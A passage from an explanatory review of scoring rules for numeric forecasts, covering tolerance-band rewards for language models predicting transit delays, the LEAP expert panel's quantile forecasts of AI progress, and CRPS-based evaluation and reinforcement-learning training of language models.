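The number α sets how quickly credit falls as the error grows. With α = 2, the shaped reward is FutureWorld's formula with a fixed window. With a very large α, the reward becomes all or nothing.

For comparison, the researchers fitted ordinary regression methods to features of the alerts. They also tried two simple forecasts, the average duration for that type of incident and the average over all incidents.

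| Method | Average error, minutes | Within 5 minutes | Within 10 | Within 30 | Within 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama model, shaped reward, 10-minute tolerance | 39.9 | **47.1%** | 60.1% | 79.1% | 86.8% |
| Qwen model, shaped reward, 30-minute tolerance | 38.5 | 43.1% | **63.7%** | 80.7% | 87.6% |
| Best regression | **30.9** | 34.9% | 56.3% | **81.3%** | 89.9% |
| Average for the type of incident | 41.7 | 22.6% | 43.0% | 69.2% | 79.3% |
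| Average of all incidents | 50.6 | 3.1% | 7.4% | 37.6% | **91.4%** |

The best language model came within 5 minutes 47.1% of the time (third column), 35% more often than the best regression. But its average error was 9 minutes larger. Its squared error was also larger, which suggests occasional very large misses. We would expect this from a model that aims for the most likely narrow band. Most delays are short, so that band is near the bottom of the range, and the model's error is large when a delay lasts for hours.

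The bottom row shows that a wide tolerance band can measure very little. Ignoring the alert and always answering about 43 minutes is within an hour more often than any other method in the table, because that answer counts as right for any true value from zero to 103 minutes.

Training on the band explains only part of why the model did well on the band and badly on everything else. When the researchers trained the Qwen model on plain absolute error instead, its accuracy within 5 minutes fell by only 2.9%, to about 42%, still well above the regression's. Its average error rose by 2.3%, even though it was now being trained to reduce that error. Most of the gap between the language models and the regressions must therefore come from something other than the band, possibly the type of model or the short training, which lasted only 100 steps.

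Comparisons within one model are better evidence of the tolerance band's effect. Widening the Llama model's tolerance from 10 minutes to 30 reduced its average error by 2.9%, but also reduced its accuracy within 5 minutes by 11.3%. Keeping the tolerance at 10 minutes and lowering α from 2 to 0.5 reduced the average error by 9.2% and the accuracy within 5 minutes by 7.4%. There is a trade-off between the two measures, but it is much smaller than the headline comparison suggests. The prompt mattered about as much as the reward. When the researchers gave the Qwen model a table of typical durations for each type of incident, its average error fell by 11% and its accuracy within 5 minutes fell by 8.9%.

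The Qwen model trained with the hit-or-miss reward landed within 30 minutes about 77% of the time, against 81% for the same model trained with the shaped reward, even though the hit-or-miss reward directly targets that measure. This is probably because the hit-or-miss reward gives the model too little to learn from. If all eight answers to an alert are within 30 minutes, they all get a reward of 1, so the reward doesn't distinguish an answer 2 minutes out from one 25 minutes out.

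Dhaliwal, Tadayon and colleagues (2026), in *From Critic to Confidence*, found something similar when they trained models to estimate the carbohydrates in a meal and the prices of household appliances. On both tasks and with both sizes of model, a hit-or-miss reward led to a larger average error than a reward that fell steadily with the size of the miss. For the smaller model, the average error on meals was 14.6 grams with the hit-or-miss reward and 11.1 grams with the other. On data unlike the training data, the hit-or-miss reward sometimes did better.

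### When a tolerance band is reasonable

A tolerance band can still be appropriate when a decision depends only on an estimate being close enough. People with diabetes choose an insulin dose from an estimate of the carbohydrates they are about to eat, and Dhaliwal and colleagues cite earlier work that treats an error of up to about 7.5 grams as acceptable. If errors within that limit do no harm, there is no reason to reward a model for reducing them. Similarly, a commuter who hears "about ten minutes" may not mind an error of two or three minutes.

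But the band often fails to reflect how much errors outside it matter. A hit-or-miss score penalizes an error of 8 grams as much as an error of 80 grams, although the second could put a patient in hospital. A better score for this decision would ignore errors of up to 7.5 grams and increase the penalty as the error grows beyond that.

Forecasters also need to know the scoring rule. If the question is "Name a number, and you win if the outcome is within 2 points of it", then 50 is an honest answer to the benchmark example, and nobody who knows the rule will mistake it for an average. If the question is only "What will the number be?", forecasters have to guess which summary the organiser wants. FutureWorld's numeric prompt doesn't include the scoring rule. In the benchmark example, a model that reported its median would have an expected score of 0.40, while an equally well-informed model that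 happened to answer 80 would have an expected score of 0.51. The difference in rank would reflect a lucky guess about the scoring. An organiser can avoid this by asking for the median and scoring absolute error, or by asking for the mean and scoring squared error.

A single number leaves out the forecaster's uncertainty. One model may put nearly all its probability on a benchmark score of 80, while another spreads its probability evenly from 65 to 95. If both answer 80, their forecasts get the same score on every outcome under any scoring rule, because the rule uses only the answer and the outcome. This also gives neither model an incentive to estimate its uncertainty.

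Han and colleagues avoid this problem in training, where every question is yes-or-no, the model answers with a probability, and the reward is the Brier score, which is strictly proper. The uncertainty is lost only on benchmark questions about quantities.

Dhaliwal and colleagues recover some of the uncertainty that a single number leaves out. They use a by-product of training, a second network called the critic, which learns to predict the reward an answer will earn. If the reward is minus the absolute error, a good critic's prediction amounts to an estimate of how far off the answer is likely to be. In their tests, the critic's predictions identified unreliable answers better than the confidence the models stated in words. That would help a patient decide when to check an estimate by hand. But in the benchmark example, a perfect critic would predict only that the answer 73.3 is likely to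 be off by about 14 points, without showing the 40% chance of no progress at all.

A question about migration into the Chinese province of Hebei, from the study by Wei and colleagues, shows the loss in practice. The outcome was 4.48. Four days ahead, their system answered 35.20 because it had found the wrong statistic. A day later it answered 5.46. The system keeps notes between attempts, and after the second one it stored an instruction to keep confidence low until it found a figure for the right statistic, but the benchmark received only the number 5.46.

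## An expert panel's quantile forecasts of AI progress

The Forecasting Research Institute asks for three quantiles in the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), the recurring survey behind the forecasts of data-centre capacity and release restrictions quoted earlier. This format is a compromise between FutureWorld's, in which models can give only one number, and FluSight's, in which teams had to fill in as many as 131 bins for each quantity. A busy person can think about three numbers, and they show roughly how unsure that person is.

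*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the panel and its first three surveys. The 339 experts who completed at least one of these surveys were 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. The institute puts the same questions to 60 superforecasters, who have outstanding records in earlier forecasting tournaments, and to about 1,400 members of the US public. A survey has five or six questions and takes the median expert 44 minutes.

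For one question, the panel forecast the share of US electricity that will go to training and running AI systems in 2027, 2030 and 2040. The share was about 1% at the time. The median expert's central forecast is 7% for 2030 and 12% for 2040.

Another question asks what share of US working hours generative AI will assist. For 2030, the median expert's three quantiles are 9%, 18% and 28%. The institute gets the 9% by taking the median of all the experts' 25% quantiles, and the other two in the same way, so the three numbers describe a typical expert's uncertainty. Murphy and colleagues also pool the experts' distributions into one, and the middle half of the pooled distribution runs from 7.3% to 34.6%. It is wider because it includes the disagreement between experts as well as each expert's uncertainty. Across all the questions that let panellists express uncertainty, disagreement accounts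 for 51% of the variation, and individual uncertainty, which a survey that collected only medians would have missed, accounts for 49%.

### What the panel pays for

Experts receive a flat fee of $166.67 for each survey they complete, superforecasters $83.33 and members of the public $8. The institute also awards prizes for accuracy and for good written explanations. People and language models judge the explanations, and the institute keeps the criteria secret so that participants can't tailor their explanations to them.

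The institute measures the accuracy of probabilities with the Brier score, single numbers with the squared error, and quantiles with the *quantile loss*, which Murphy and colleagues call the S-score. Lower scores are better. Under each rule, forecasters get the best expected score by reporting honestly, which for a single number means reporting their mean. But Murphy and colleagues note that panellists may lose this incentive if their pay doesn't rise in step with their accuracy. For example, large prizes for the top few can reward exaggeration.

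The institute also has to put scores from different questions on a common scale, because an error of 5 percentage points can't be compared directly with an error of 5 billion dollars. It does this with a mean and a standard deviation, and leaves the full method to a later publication. Dividing every score by a number fixed in advance doesn't change which report is best, but dividing by the spread of the panel's scores on that question might, because the spread depends on the outcome. FinForesight's relative error had a similar problem.

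### Why the honest quantile is the best report

Write τ for the probability attached to the quantile (0.25 for the 25% quantile), q for the number the forecaster reports and y for the outcome. The quantile loss is

τ × (y − q) if the outcome is above the report, and

(1 − τ) × (q − y) if the outcome is below it.

Suppose a panellist's 25% quantile for AI's share of electricity in 2030 is 4%. If the share turns out to be 8%, the forecast was 4 points too low and the loss is 0.25 × 4 = 1. If it is 2%, the forecast was only 2 points too high, but the loss is 0.75 × 2 = 1.5.

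To find the best report, imagine raising q slightly. With probability 1 − F(q) the outcome is above q and the loss falls by τ per unit, and with probability F(q) it is below q and the loss rises by 1 − τ per unit. The expected change per unit is therefore

(1 − τ) × F(q) − τ × (1 − F(q)) = F(q) − τ.

This derivative is negative when q is below the forecaster's true quantile and positive when q is above it, so the expected loss is lowest at that quantile, where F(q) = τ by definition.

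For the 25% quantile, the quantile loss penalizes an overestimate three times as heavily as an underestimate of the same size, so the forecaster should pick a number that the outcome is three times as likely to exceed as to fall below. For the median, the two penalties are equal, and the loss is half the absolute error.

Unlike the influenza score, the quantile loss has no band around the outcome that a forecaster could exploit. It also stays finite however badly a forecast misses, so the organiser doesn't need a floor like FluSight's −10.

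### From quantiles to intervals

Two quantiles make an interval. The 25% and 75% quantiles, for example, are the ends of a central 50% interval. If α is the probability left outside the interval, l its lower end and u its upper end, the *interval score* is

(u − l) + (2/α) × (the distance by which the outcome misses the interval).

Lower scores are better, and the second term is zero if the interval contains the outcome. For a 50% interval, α is 0.5, so the score rises by one point for each unit of width and by four points for each unit of distance between the interval and an outcome outside it.

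The interval score is the sum of the two quantile losses multiplied by 2/α. If the outcome lies inside the interval, the losses are (α/2) × (y − l) and (α/2) × (u − y). They add up to (α/2) × (u − l), and multiplying by 2/α leaves the width, u − l. If the outcome lies below the interval, the losses add up to (α/2) × (u − l) plus the distance l − y, and multiplying by 2/α gives the width plus a penalty of (2/α) × (l − y). An outcome above the interval works the same way. Multiplying by a positive constant doesn't change which report is best, so reporting honest quantiles also minimises the expected interval score.

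To see the trade-off in numbers, take a forecaster who believes that every value from 0 to 100 is equally likely and has to give a 50% interval centred on 50:

| Reported 50% interval | Chance that it contains the outcome | Width | Expected penalty for missing | Expected interval score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 to 50 | 0% | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 40 to 60 | 20% | 20 | 64 | 84 |
| 25 to 75 (honest) | 50% | 50 | 25 | **75** |
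| 10 to 90 | 80% | 80 | 4 | 84 |
| 0 to 100 | 100% | 100 | 0 | 100 |

Overconfidence and excess caution are penalized equally here. Moving each end of the interval inward by 15 raises the expected penalty from 75 to 84, and so does moving each end outward by 15. The forecaster also can't give an infinitely wide interval, as in the coverage contest, without incurring an infinite penalty.

Small departures from honesty barely worsen the expected score, though. An interval from 20 to 80 has an expected score of 76, one point worse than the honest interval's. The extra loss grows with the square of the error, so a forecaster who is already roughly right gains little from another half-hour of thought. Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI who sits on the panel, describes some of their own forecasts as "formal (if rushed)" in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026).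 A proper score removes the reason to misreport, but the institute may have to rely on its flat fees and the panellists' interest to get careful work.

An organiser who collects several intervals can combine them in the *weighted interval score*. Suppose the forecaster gives a median m and K intervals. The score is

[½ × |y − m| + the sum of (α/2) × (interval score) over the K intervals] ÷ (K + ½).

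Each weight of α/2 cancels the 2/α in the interval score, so a miss adds one point per unit, whichever interval the outcome falls outside. Width adds 0.25 points per unit for a 50% interval but only 0.05 for a 90% interval, which is why the 90% interval should be wider. The weighted interval score equals twice the average quantile loss over all the reported quantiles. If LEAP adds up the losses on its three quantiles, the total is 1.5 times the weighted interval score for a median and one interval.

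Epidemic forecasters popularized the weighted interval score after the argument over the influenza contest. COVID-19 forecasting projects in the US, Europe, and Germany and Poland adopted this quantile format, and Bosse (2024) later developed software for scoring forecasts in it. The US project asked for up to 23 quantiles, from 1% to 99%. As the number of evenly spaced quantiles grows, the weighted interval score approaches the CRPS.

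### What three quantiles leave unpaid

Half of a forecaster's probability lies outside the interval from the 25% to the 75% quantile, and LEAP's usual questions don't reward forecasters for working out how it is spread there. Suppose two panellists both report 9%, 18% and 28% for AI-assisted working hours in 2030. One is sure that the share will stay below 40%, while the other sees a 10% chance that it will exceed 80%. They will get the same score whatever the outcome. If it is 85%, for example, both will have a total quantile loss of 95.25.

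Much of the concern about AI is about very fast changes that are unlikely but possible. A 10% chance of such a change could matter more to an employment ministry or a grid operator than whether the median forecast is 18% or 20%.

AI progress has been much faster than some of the panel's central forecasts. In mid-2025, the median expert expected the best AI system to score 75% on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2030. According to Todd, AI reached 94% in September 2026. In late 2025, the median expert's central forecast for accuracy on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, was 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had reached that figure by the time the Forecasting Research Institute published the forecasts. The quantile loss will penalise a panellist for setting the 75% quantile too low on such questions. But two panellists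 who gave the same quantiles will get the same loss, even if one thought there was a 20% chance of progress this fast and the other thought the chance was one in a thousand.

To draw a whole distribution from three numbers, Murphy and colleagues fit a standard curve to each panellist's quantiles. They use a beta distribution for quantities with both a minimum and a maximum, and a gamma distribution for quantities with only one limit. The two panellists in the example would get the same curve, so the pooled curves in the white paper don't recover the missing information. They warn that the results may be less reliable in the tails, where the curve is an extrapolation.

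Asking for wider intervals fixes much of this. Suppose the same two panellists also have to give a 95% quantile, and report 38% and 85%. If the outcome is 20%, their extra losses are 0.90 and 3.25, a difference of 2.35 points. If the outcome is 85%, the extra losses are 44.65 and zero. The higher forecast usually scores slightly worse but scores much better in the extreme case, and the expected extra losses are equal when the chance of the extreme outcome is 5%.

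The same holds for the intervals of the forecaster with the uniform belief. Suppose this forecaster gives an honest median and 50% interval, but lazily repeats 25 to 75 as the 90% interval. That interval has an expected interval score of 175, against 95 for the honest 5 to 95, and the expected weighted interval score rises from 14.4 to 16. If the organiser had asked only for the three inner quantiles, the forecaster's laziness would not have affected the score.

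LEAP has collected forecasts further into the tail on at least one question. Its fourth survey asked when at least three companies with five or fewer full-time employees would first report valuations of $10 billion or more. The median expert gave a 50% chance of this by the end of 2032 and a 5% chance by the end of 2027.

Asking for more quantiles makes more work for the panellists, however, and still leaves out what lies beyond the outermost one. A 95% quantile, for example, doesn't show what the forecaster expects in the worst 1% of cases. For those, it may be better to name a threshold and ask for the probability of crossing it. It also takes many questions to tell from scores who judges extremes well, because outcomes should exceed a well-calibrated 95% quantile only about once in twenty questions. A survey of five or six questions will often have no such outcome.

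### Do forecasters need to understand the score?

A reasonable objection to proper scoring is that most people have never heard of quantile loss, and a rule can hardly encourage honesty if forecasters can't tell what it rewards.

Spencer Greenberg took the objection furthest in *Calibration Scoring Rules for Practical Prediction Training* (2018), which is about software that teaches people to make calibrated predictions. Greenberg argues that such software should give users intuitive feedback, and that its designers may sometimes give up propriety to do so. People who practise alone have no prize to win by misreporting, but they may stop practising if the score baffles or discourages them.

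The argument is much weaker for a panel that pays for accuracy, because panelists can earn money by misreporting. Even in training, learners who adjust to feedback from an improper score may pick up its bias without meaning to cheat. A designer could avoid this by using an improper rule with a small bias, or by showing learners their calibration as well as their points.

Panellists also don't need to follow the algebra. An organiser can tell them that honest quantiles have the best expected score, and explain why using the three-to-one penalties for the 25% quantile or a table like the one above. LEAP shows its panellists an explanation of quantile forecasts and the historical data next to each question, and lets them drag their quantiles up and down on a chart.

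Misunderstanding a question may do more damage than misunderstanding how forecasts are scored. Murphy and colleagues had to exclude a question about AI in school classrooms because panellists interpreted it in opposite ways. A proper scoring rule would still have encouraged each panellist to answer honestly, but they would have been answering different questions.

### Questions that resolve too late to pay

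A panellist has little financial reason to work hard on a forecast for 2040 if the prize for it will come in 2041. Even a question with a clear answer can resolve late. LEAP asked whether AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by the end of 2027, 2030 or 2040. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a $1 million prize for each of these seven mathematics problems. OpenAI announced an AI solution to one of them in September 2026, but it had not been formally validated when Todd wrote about it in October, and he expects that validation could take several years. LEAP's question resolves as "No" unless there is a credible report from the Clay institute, so a panellist who gave a 95% chance for 2027 could be right that AI would solve a problem by then and still get a very poor score.

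Other questions will never have an objective answer. One asks how AI's impact by 2040 will compare with that of earlier technologies, from a leading brand of windscreen wipers to the rise of humans. The institute doesn't plan to resolve this question. It asks panellists for their true beliefs and offers ten $200 prizes for the best explanations. Panellists gain nothing by misreporting their probabilities or by improving them, as with the rule that gives every forecast a score of zero.

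The institute has two other ways to score forecasts when the facts aren't available. The first is to wait until the date in question and ask the panel for its best estimate of the true value. Murphy and colleagues cite a 2021 paper by Ezra Karger (now the white paper's senior author) and others, which found that combined expert forecasts of a similar kind were accurate in hindsight. The second is to score forecasters against each other without waiting. In *reciprocal scoring*, which *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* proposes for questions about catastrophes, top forecasters earn rewards by predicting each other's judgments. LEAP hadn't used reciprocal scoring or anything like it in its first three surveys, but the institute was running experiments to find a method that encourages accuracy and that forecasters can understand.

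These two approaches reward different knowledge. Imagine an employee of an AI company who has seen unreleased results and believes there is a 60% chance that AI will reach some milestone by 2030, while expecting the other panellists to say 20%. If the institute scores the employee against what the others say today, the best answer is 20%, and the private information never reaches the public. If it scores the employee against what the panel will say in 2030, the others will have seen the results by then, so it pays to use the information now. (In practice, several LEAP panellists skip questions on which they have inside information.)

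Reciprocal scoring still has a sensible rationale, because the easiest way to predict what a group of careful forecasters will conclude may be to study the question carefully. This works best when everyone has the same evidence and expects the others to make an effort. But if the whole group shares a mistake, a forecaster who spots it will score best by repeating it.

### The misreported scenario question

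The panel's best-known number came from a question about three scenarios for AI progress by the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant. In the rapid scenario, it can match or surpass the best human minds, write prize-worthy novels and compress years of research into weeks or months. LEAP asked experts what percentage of its panellists would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for what had happened. The average expert answered 23% for rapid progress and 28% for slow.

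The white paper first reported this as a 23% chance of rapid progress. A commenter on *Introducing LEAP*, the institute's launch post, compared this to confusing a candidate's expected vote share with their chance of winning. A forecast that Joe Biden will get 55% of the vote doesn't mean he has a 55% chance of becoming president.

The pseudonymous blogger titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, separated three questions that the white paper had run together: how likely rapid progress is, how likely the panel is to choose "rapid" more often than any other answer, and what share of the panel will choose it. They can have quite different answers. Suppose a panellist thinks there is a 23% chance of rapid progress. If progress is rapid, the panellist expects 90% of the panel to say so, and if it isn't, 20% will say so anyway. The expected share is then

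0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20% = 36%.

LEAP scores single numbers by squared error, which rewards the mean, so 36% is the best answer. Under absolute error, the best answer would be the median, 20%. The forecaster's belief about rapid progress, 23%, isn't the best answer under either score.

We can't work backwards without knowing what the panellists were thinking. A panellist who is certain that 23% of the panel will choose "rapid", perhaps because they expect an argument about definitions, should answer 23%. So should a panellist who sees a 20% chance of a transformed world, in which 95% of the panel would choose "rapid", and an 80% chance that only 5% will. Asking for three quantiles would have distinguished the two, since the first would honestly report 23%, 23% and 23%, and the second 5%, 5% and 5%. But the second panellist's report would still have omitted the 20% chance, because it lies above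 the 75% quantile.

The panellists also may not have answered the question as written. Its text is three and a half pages long, mostly describing the scenarios, and one superforecaster, David Mathers, admitted misreading it. Nobody can tell how many panellists gave their probability of rapid progress instead of a share of the panel, but if many did, the original report may have been closer to what they meant than the corrected one.

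After the criticism, the institute changed the text to say that the average expert thinks 23% of panellists will choose the rapid scenario. It defended the design by saying that people may still disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true, whereas the institute can count the panel's votes. Karger added that the question separates the views of a stubborn panellist, who will say "rapid" whatever happens, from that panellist's forecast of how everyone else will vote. Karger also pointed out that each of the white paper's five main findings rests on several pieces of evidence. titotal accepted that the error didn't undermine the rest of the white paper, but replied that one question can't separate a forecaster's view of AI from their view of the panel.

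titotal's remedy is to ask for both. Panellists would give their own probability for each scenario, which the institute couldn't score, and then the probability that each scenario would be the panel's most common choice, which it could. The unscored answer is what most readers want to know. The scored one would give the institute a way to check who forecasts well, though only about the panel's verdict.

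A later LEAP question is closer to this design, and this time panellists gave a probability rather than a share of the vote. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that in spring 2026 the median expert gave an 80% probability that, before 2100, more than half of LEAP panellists will agree that artificial general intelligence exists. The definition requires a commercial system that outperforms strong professionals at nearly all economically useful desk work, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

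The experts also gave quantiles for the year, assuming it happens before 2100. The median expert's are 2039, 2050 and 2065. Because of that condition, someone with exactly these views would give a 40% chance of the panel agreeing by 2050 (80% of 50%) and 60% by 2065, so their overall chance would reach 50% in the late 2050s rather than in 2050. If the panel never agrees, there will be no year to score the three quantiles against, and the institute won't know that until 2100.

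## Language models tested and trained with the CRPS

LEAP's three quantiles give panellists no reason to think about how the outer half of their probability is spread. The *continuous ranked probability score* (CRPS) covers the whole cumulative curve, so an error anywhere on it raises the score, and lower scores are better. Few people would draw a whole curve for every question, but a language model can write one out in seconds or answer the same question a dozen times. Researchers now use the CRPS to test and train language models.

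### Three formulas for one score

The first formula compares two curves:

CRPS(F, y) = ∫ (F(x) − 1{x ≥ y})² dx

F(x) is the probability the forecast gives to an outcome of x or less. The term 1{x ≥ y} is 0 when x is below the actual outcome y and 1 otherwise, which is the curve for a forecast that is certain of y. The CRPS is the squared difference between the two curves, integrated over all values of x.

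Suppose a model answers a question three times, with 3, 4 and 8, and each answer is given a probability of one third. The outcome is 5.

| Values of x | Forecast's curve | Curve of someone who knew the answer | Squared gap | Squared gap × width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 to 4 | 1/3 | 0 | 1/9 | 1/9 |
| 4 to 5 | 2/3 | 0 | 4/9 | 4/9 |
| 5 to 8 | 2/3 | 1 | 1/9 | 3/9 |
| **CRPS** | | | | **8/9, or 0.89** |

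The second formula is twice the average quantile loss over every quantile from 0% to 100%. In the example, the quantiles are 3 in the bottom third, 4 in the middle third and 8 in the top third. Their average loss is 4/9, and doubling it gives 8/9 again.

The third formula needs only draws from the forecast:

CRPS = (average distance from a draw to the outcome) − ½ × (average distance between two draws)

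The three answers are 2, 1 and 3 away from the outcome, an average of 2. Two answers picked at random, with repeats allowed, are 20/9 apart on average. Subtracting half of that from 2 gives a CRPS of 8/9. This version is the most convenient for language models because a researcher can sample answers without asking for a curve. If a model gives a single number, the second term is zero and the CRPS is the absolute error, so a researcher can compare that model with one that gives a distribution.

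The first formula leads to a short proof that the CRPS is strictly proper. At any value x, F(x) is the forecast's answer to the yes-or-no question "Will the outcome be x or less?", and the squared gap is the Brier score for that question. So the CRPS adds up the Brier scores for every possible threshold. Write G for the curve the forecaster believes. The expected Brier score was (p − q)² + q(1 − q), and adding it up over the thresholds gives

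expected CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − G(x))² dx + ∫ G(x)(1 − G(x)) dx.

The report affects only the first term, which is zero only if the forecaster reports the curve they believe.

### What a single threshold leaves out

Many benchmarks test forecasts at only one of these thresholds. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) automatically generates questions from data series, such as whether the number of protests in Niger will rise by at least 10%. At launch, such series supplied 4,375 of the 6,435 questions in its bank. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (Wang, Wang and Deng, 2026) similarly generates questions from official statistics and company earnings. One asks whether the first estimate of UK economic growth for the second quarter of 2026 will exceed the 0.6% first published for the previous quarter. Both benchmarks use the Brier score.

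This has the advantage of putting every question on the same scale from 0 to 1. Nobody has to decide how an error in a count of protests compares with an error in a growth rate, and the same set can include questions about data and elections. Wang and colleagues also compute each threshold by a fixed rule from figures published earlier, so the outcome can't influence the choice.

But the Brier score then depends on the height of the curve at one point. Suppose two forecasters both see a 30% chance that UK growth will exceed 0.6%. The first gives a 30% chance to growth of 0.7% and a 70% chance to growth of 0.5%. The second gives a 30% chance to growth of 0.7%, a 50% chance to growth of 0.5% and a 20% chance to a slump to −1%.

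| Growth | Brier score of either forecaster | CRPS of the first | CRPS of the second, who allows for a slump |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1.0% | 0.09 | 1.52 | 0.98 |
| 0.5% | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| 0.7% | 0.49 | 0.10 | 0.16 |

Under the CRPS, the second forecaster scores slightly worse in a normal quarter but much better in a slump, and does better on average if the chance of a slump is above 10%. Under the Brier score, the two forecasters tie whatever happens, so neither has a reason to consider recessions.

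A benchmark could recover much of the curve by including questions about five or six thresholds for the same number. Each data question in ForecastBench covers eight dates, from a week to ten years ahead, but uses the same threshold for all of them.

### OpenEstimate

In *OpenEstimate*, Renda, Ross and colleagues (2025) asked language models for whole distributions. The questions were about existing statistics, such as the average weight of US adults who have diabetes and a certain level of mercury in their blood, rather than future events. The researchers computed 178 statistics from three databases, covering public health (74), company finance (61) and jobs (43). They chose up to three conditions at random for each statistic, so the exact answer probably didn't appear in any model's training data, though a model could still make a sensible estimate from general knowledge of the subject.

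The researchers asked models for a normal, lognormal or beta distribution and its parameters. The parameters are easy to get wrong. For example, a lognormal distribution takes its centre on a logarithmic scale, so the researchers warned in the prompt that entering 30 to mean 30 dollars would give a median of about ten trillion dollars. They also tried asking for five quantiles, from 5% to 95%, but this made little difference to the results.

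The CRPS has the same units as the quantity being estimated, so scores for cholesterol and venture funding can't be averaged directly. Renda and colleagues divided each model's CRPS by that of a simple statistical estimate, which started with almost no prior knowledge and used five records drawn at random from the relevant group. A ratio below 1 means the model's distribution scored better than one based on five patients, companies or job adverts.

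| Model | Finance | Health | Jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 1.01 | 1.17 | 2.42 |
| o3-mini | 0.99 | 1.35 | 3.17 |
| Qwen3-235B | 1.04 | 1.65 | 2.50 |
| GPT-4o | 1.10 | 1.86 | 3.31 |
| Llama 3 70B | 1.13 | 2.76 | 4.56 |

Only one ratio is slightly below 1; the rest are not. (A sixth model, Llama 3 8B, got the units wrong and had a ratio of 19 on the health questions.) The baseline is easy to match in finance because a few companies raise enormous sums, which makes five random companies a poor guide to the average. Five salaries are a much better guide. The low ratios in finance therefore don't necessarily mean that the models contained more information about start-ups than about salaries.

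The paper presents the CRPS as its measure of calibration, but the score also depends on sharpness. The researchers tested calibration more directly by dividing each distribution into four equally likely quarters and counting how often the true value fell in each. For every family of models, the bottom quarter contained more than 25% of the true values, so the models tended to overestimate. In finance, the top quarter also contained too many, a sign of overconfidence. Overall, the distributions were too narrow in finance and health and too wide for jobs. The CRPS ratios alone could not show that the models were overconfident in the field where their ratios were best and underconfident in the one where they were worst.

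Newer models are also overconfident. In *QuantSightBench*, Qin and Andriushchenko (2026) asked 11 models for 90% intervals on 1,000 questions about numbers in the news and let them search older articles. Gemini 3.1 Pro's intervals contained the outcome most often, 79.1% of the time, and DeepSeek v3.2's least often, 61.5%. The models widened their intervals on questions where their estimates were further off, but not by enough. The benchmark also reports an interval score, computed on logarithms, which sometimes ranks models differently from coverage. GPT-5.4 had slightly better coverage than GPT-5.1 (75.3% against 74.6%), but GPT-5.1 had a clearly better interval score.

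Researchers can also build a distribution from sampled forecasts instead of asking the model for one. *Rethinking Multimodal Time-Series Forecasting Evaluation* (2026) reports a test with ten sampled forecasts per case, in which three language models all had a lower CRPS than three models built for numerical series. Only the language models could read the text that accompanied the numbers.

### Why scoring answers one by one removes the spread

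Sampling works only if a model's answers vary about as much as its uncertainty warrants, and ordinary reinforcement learning tends to remove that variation. As in the transit study, such training makes a model's better-rewarded answers more likely. If each answer's reward depends only on that answer, the model's average reward is a weighted average of its answers' expected rewards. This average can't exceed the highest expected reward, so the model does best by always giving the answer with that reward.

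With squared error, the expected penalty for an answer drawn at random is

variance of the outcome + (average answer − mean outcome)² + variance of the answers.

The last term only makes the score worse, so training pushes all the answers towards the mean. Absolute error pushes them towards the median instead, and the transit study's tolerance rewards push them towards the middle of the best band. A hundred samples from the trained model would then barely differ, however uncertain the outcome was.

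Park, Chae and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning over Predictive Distributions for LLM Regression*, avoid this by scoring the answers as a set. They compute the CRPS of all the answers together, then remove one answer and compute it again. The reward for that answer is the amount by which the score gets worse without it. Using the three answers from before, whose joint CRPS was 0.89:

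| Answer (outcome 5) | Reward under squared error | CRPS of the other two answers | Reward for its contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −4 | 1.00 | 0.11 |
| 4 | −1 | 1.25 | 0.36 |
| 8 | −9 | 1.25 | 0.36 |

The answer 8 has the largest squared error, yet it receives the same reward as 4, the closest answer. This is because 8 is the only answer above the outcome, and without it the set would put no probability on 5 or anything higher. The answer 3 receives the smallest reward because 4 is on the same side of the outcome and closer. Training compares each reward with the group's average of 0.28, so it makes 4 and 8 more likely and 3 less likely.

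The main experiments used a model with 4 billion parameters and 12 answers per question. The model predicted how long a piece of GPU code would take to run, how much memory a Python program would use, and three chemical properties of molecules. The baselines were a model trained to copy the correct number (supervised fine-tuning) and one trained by reinforcement learning on squared error. The table gives the CRPS, rescaled within each task.

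| Task | Copying the correct number | Squared error | Contribution to the set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running time | **0.307** | 0.411 | 0.339 |
| Memory | 0.071 | 0.072 | **0.070** |
| Solubility | 0.307 | 0.296 | **0.279** |
| Hydration energy | 0.460 | 0.478 | **0.420** |
| Lipophilicity | 0.505 | 0.561 | **0.498** |

Training with squared error almost eliminated the variation in the model's answers on some tasks. For memory use, the standard deviation of the answers was 0.002 bytes, compared with 303 bytes with the new reward and 2,070 bytes for the model trained by copying. The coverage of 90% intervals was off by an average of 42 percentage points with squared error, 15 with copying and 3 with the new reward. The researchers measured coverage after applying the same correction to the width of every method's intervals, so these errors don't describe the models' raw answers.

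Besides improving the spread of the model's answers, the new reward gave their average a smaller error than either alternative did on all five tasks, perhaps because errors in opposite directions partly cancel out. The exception for the CRPS is the running times, where the new reward produced answers with about a third of the spread of the copying model's, and a few very large misses raised its average score. Without the worst 2% of cases, its average was slightly better than the copying model's. But a wider distribution should protect against large misses, so they are a poor thing to exclude.

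### How training can undo a proper score

Park and colleagues note that their reward isn't guaranteed to be proper, because it uses a small set of answers. When the formula averages the distances between n answers, it includes each answer's zero distance to itself, so the average is only (n − 1)/n of what it would be without those zeros. With one answer, the spread term is zero and only absolute error remains, which brings back the collapse.

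To see how much this matters with 12 answers, take one threshold. Let q be the true probability that the outcome falls below it and p the probability that an answer does. The expected squared gap is

(p − q)² + q(1 − q) + p(1 − p)/n.

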